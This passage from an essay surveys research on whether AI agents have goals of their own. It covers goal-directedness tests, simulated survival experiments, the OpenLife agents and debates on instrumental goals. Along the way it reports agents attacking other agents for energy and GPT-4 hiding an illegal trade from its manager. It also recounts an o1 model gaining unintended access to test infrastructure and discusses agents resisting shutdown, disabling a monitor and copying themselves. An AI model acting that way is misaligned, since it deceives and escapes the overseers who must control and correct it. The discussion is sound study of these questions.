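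The score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that follows a fixed rule can get the highest possible score if the outcomes are its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that applying the measure to the text a language model writes would not be very insightful. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly would score as highly per decision as the perfect mouse. Dennett could accept that result, but for everyone else the measure shows how strong the evidence for a goal is without showing whose goal it is.

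MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's inner workings might eventually work better than observing its behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them. Bush and colleagues did something close to such an experiment when they altered the Sokoban plans.

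Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability, since a system can fail at a task because it is incapable or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. They asked language models to stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were usually a little wrong but that it could repeat as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues had tested separately how well each model could estimate a block's height, so they could calculate how well it would do if it used that ability fully. The score is

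$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where *R* is the model's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of choosing at random, and *R*_c is the result of full use of its ability. If random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of ability would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm, the score is 0.75.

Most models scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

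Another of their tests relates to Barandiaran and Rama's requirement that an agent be able to try again after a failure. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, and the tower fell down partway through. Models with higher scores on the main tasks were generally more likely to rebuild it. This supports the view that some language models meet at least part of Barandiaran and Rama's account.

In all these tests, the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its goals weakly, or that it strongly pursues a goal other than the one in the prompt.

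### Energy, attack and poison

Staying alive is the goal we would most expect an organism to have as its own. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether language agents would pursue it without being told to. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid and had a store of energy. Moving used 2 units, staying put used 1, and an agent with no energy left died and disappeared from the grid. The prompt described the rules and possible actions but contained no instruction to survive.

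In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Each could share its energy or kill the other agent for its energy. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure that lay either along a safe path or beyond a zone of deadly poison.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Obeyed on the safe path | Obeyed through poison |
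|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models learn survival-oriented habits from their training text. The results do show that some models avoid simulated death without being told to, but the evidence is limited. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model in each condition.

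The pattern is also evidence against a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison, yet it shared its energy with the other agent in 83.3% of trials. If an overall estimate of its prospects controlled each agent's behaviour, agents more willing to kill for energy should also tend to be less willing to enter the poison. It seems more likely that each situation evoked a different kind of story. GPT-4o's behaviour changed when the prompt mentioned a game, which fits this explanation, though a person might also care less about dying in a game.

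When an agent died, the underlying language model was unaffected. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that ascribing a survival goal to an agent sometimes helps predict what it will do. It doesn't show that the model has any stake in surviving.

### Earning a living

In *OpenLife*, a later project, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language agents a stake in their own survival. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent paid from a budget every time it used its language model, and running out of money counted as death. The agents had no assigned task. They could write to people and to one another, publish work and try to sell it.

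None of the agents earned enough to keep going. Each started with $600, and after some weeks the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. The first income any of them earned by itself was $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, from a stranger who bought a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled.

The agents did sometimes behave in ways that suited their circumstances. At first the program woke sami every five minutes, which used most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote the file describing who it was to begin with a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. Agents later gained control over how often they woke. When mass posting drew little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music that nobody had asked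 for.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the agents' situation and how much from their instructions. The software came with instructions that the agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed these and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of everything else they changed.

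OpenLife is the closest of these experiments to the self-maintenance account. An agent's notes shape its next session, in which it rewrites them, so the notes and sessions help to keep each other going. But the agents don't make or repair the language models and servers they run on, and people paid the bills. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that the agents are fully autonomous.

Barandiaran and Rama's idea of self-sustaining habits may fit the agents better, if it can apply to writing and composing as well as to bodily movement. If uro's notes about composing lead it to compose, and composing adds to those notes, then composing is a self-sustaining habit, whether or not the music earns money. Researchers could test this by deleting the notes about music and seeing whether the composing returned.

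Under van Hateren's theory, an agent's remaining budget might look like a crude fitness estimate, since it falls as death approaches. The theory would then predict larger random changes in behaviour as the money runs out. Masumori and colleagues report that agents saved money, waited and changed strategy under pressure. These could all be planned responses, and nobody measured whether the agents' behaviour became more random.

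### Where the goal came from

People can give an AI system a goal through a prompt or through training. A system might also act for the sake of its own continuation. These three cases are easy to confuse, because prompts and training can also lead a system to protect itself.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how this confusion affects research on deception. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It traded on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov points out that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure, and that changing the instructions made the illegal trade much more or less likely. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but whoever wrote the script planned the deception. The experiment therefore shows that the model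 can act deceptively for a purpose, but not that the purpose originated in the model.

Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to goals that come from training. Shkolnikov is right to warn against saying that a model invented such a goal, but the goal's origin can't settle whether it belongs to the model. Natural selection gave antelopes thirst, and parents and teachers give children many of their aims. If goals from outside were only borrowed, nobody would have goals of their own. On most accounts that tie goals to living things, the test is whether something in the system's present condition depends on pursuing the goal.

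A version of outcome devaluation could help to identify a goal of self-continuation. Suppose an agent resists being switched off during a task. Experimenters could tell it, truthfully, that a newer program will finish the task better if the agent stops now. If it then stops, it was staying on only to complete the task. If it still resists when every task it has would go better without it, staying on has become a goal in itself. The agent might still have learned that goal from stories about machines that resist being shut down, so the experimenters would also have to check whether the resistance persists when the wording changes.

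### Are borrowed goals safe?

Heylighen argues that because AI systems lack inherent values, we needn't worry about them wanting to dominate or exterminate people. Animals fight for power because their ancestors had to compete for food and mates. Developers select AI systems for pleasing their users, which, if anything, makes the systems too eager to agree. He thinks this eagerness creates a different danger, that chatbots will encourage people's delusions.

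A common argument is that an AI system can do harm while pursuing somebody else's goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, accepts that people impose an AI system's ends from outside, as they do with a bed or any other artefact, but uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to argue that this doesn't prevent such harm. Reaching an end requires certain conditions, whoever chose the end. An AI system that has to run a factory for a year must stay switched on and keep its access to electricity for that year, so it has a reason to protect both, even if it has no interest in its own survival. Fourie concludes that developers should expect and manage such tendencies, since they can't expect to remove them altogether.

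Heylighen has two answers. The first is that a language model builds plans from steps that would be plausible in human writing. If someone asks it to maximise the production of paperclips, it won't suggest making them out of people, as the AI does in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because people almost never suggest that in writing. This answers the paperclip story well, but it works less well for ordinary wrongdoing, which people often write about. Heylighen accepts that a system trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He relies on further training to prevent this.

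Heylighen's second answer is that an agent devoted to a single goal would face too many possibilities to consider. Even a 500-word reply, with 10,000 words to choose from at each step, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, more than any computer could check. An agent that wanted to eliminate every possible obstacle would indeed never finish listing them, but it doesn't need the complete list to disable one program that is monitoring it. Heylighen also cites chess as a game with too many possible sequences of moves to examine. Yet chess programs, which pursue a single fixed goal, have used good shortcuts to beat the best human players for decades.

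*OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) also provides evidence from a real test, a hacking exercise in which an o1 model had to read a secret string from a target system. The target failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network, found that it could reach the software controlling the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the string. Doing well on a test is clearly a borrowed goal, but it still led the model to gain access that nobody had meant to give it. The model did no damage, but the same sub-goal of gaining access could cause damage in another setting.

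An AI system with no goals of its own may still be dangerous, but whether it has such goals matters for safety. An agent that protects itself only to finish a task should stop resisting when someone cancels the task, provided it accepts the cancellation. An agent that had its own survival as a goal would not have that reason to stop.

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. Like van Hateren, he worries that selection among varied copies could lead them to compete with people for resources such as electricity, so he thinks giving agents this ability is probably unwise. The OpenLife agents have already designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the other agents agree that its old computer has failed. Replacing each lost agent with a single copy would not start natural selection, though it could start if the procedure allowed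 several altered copies.
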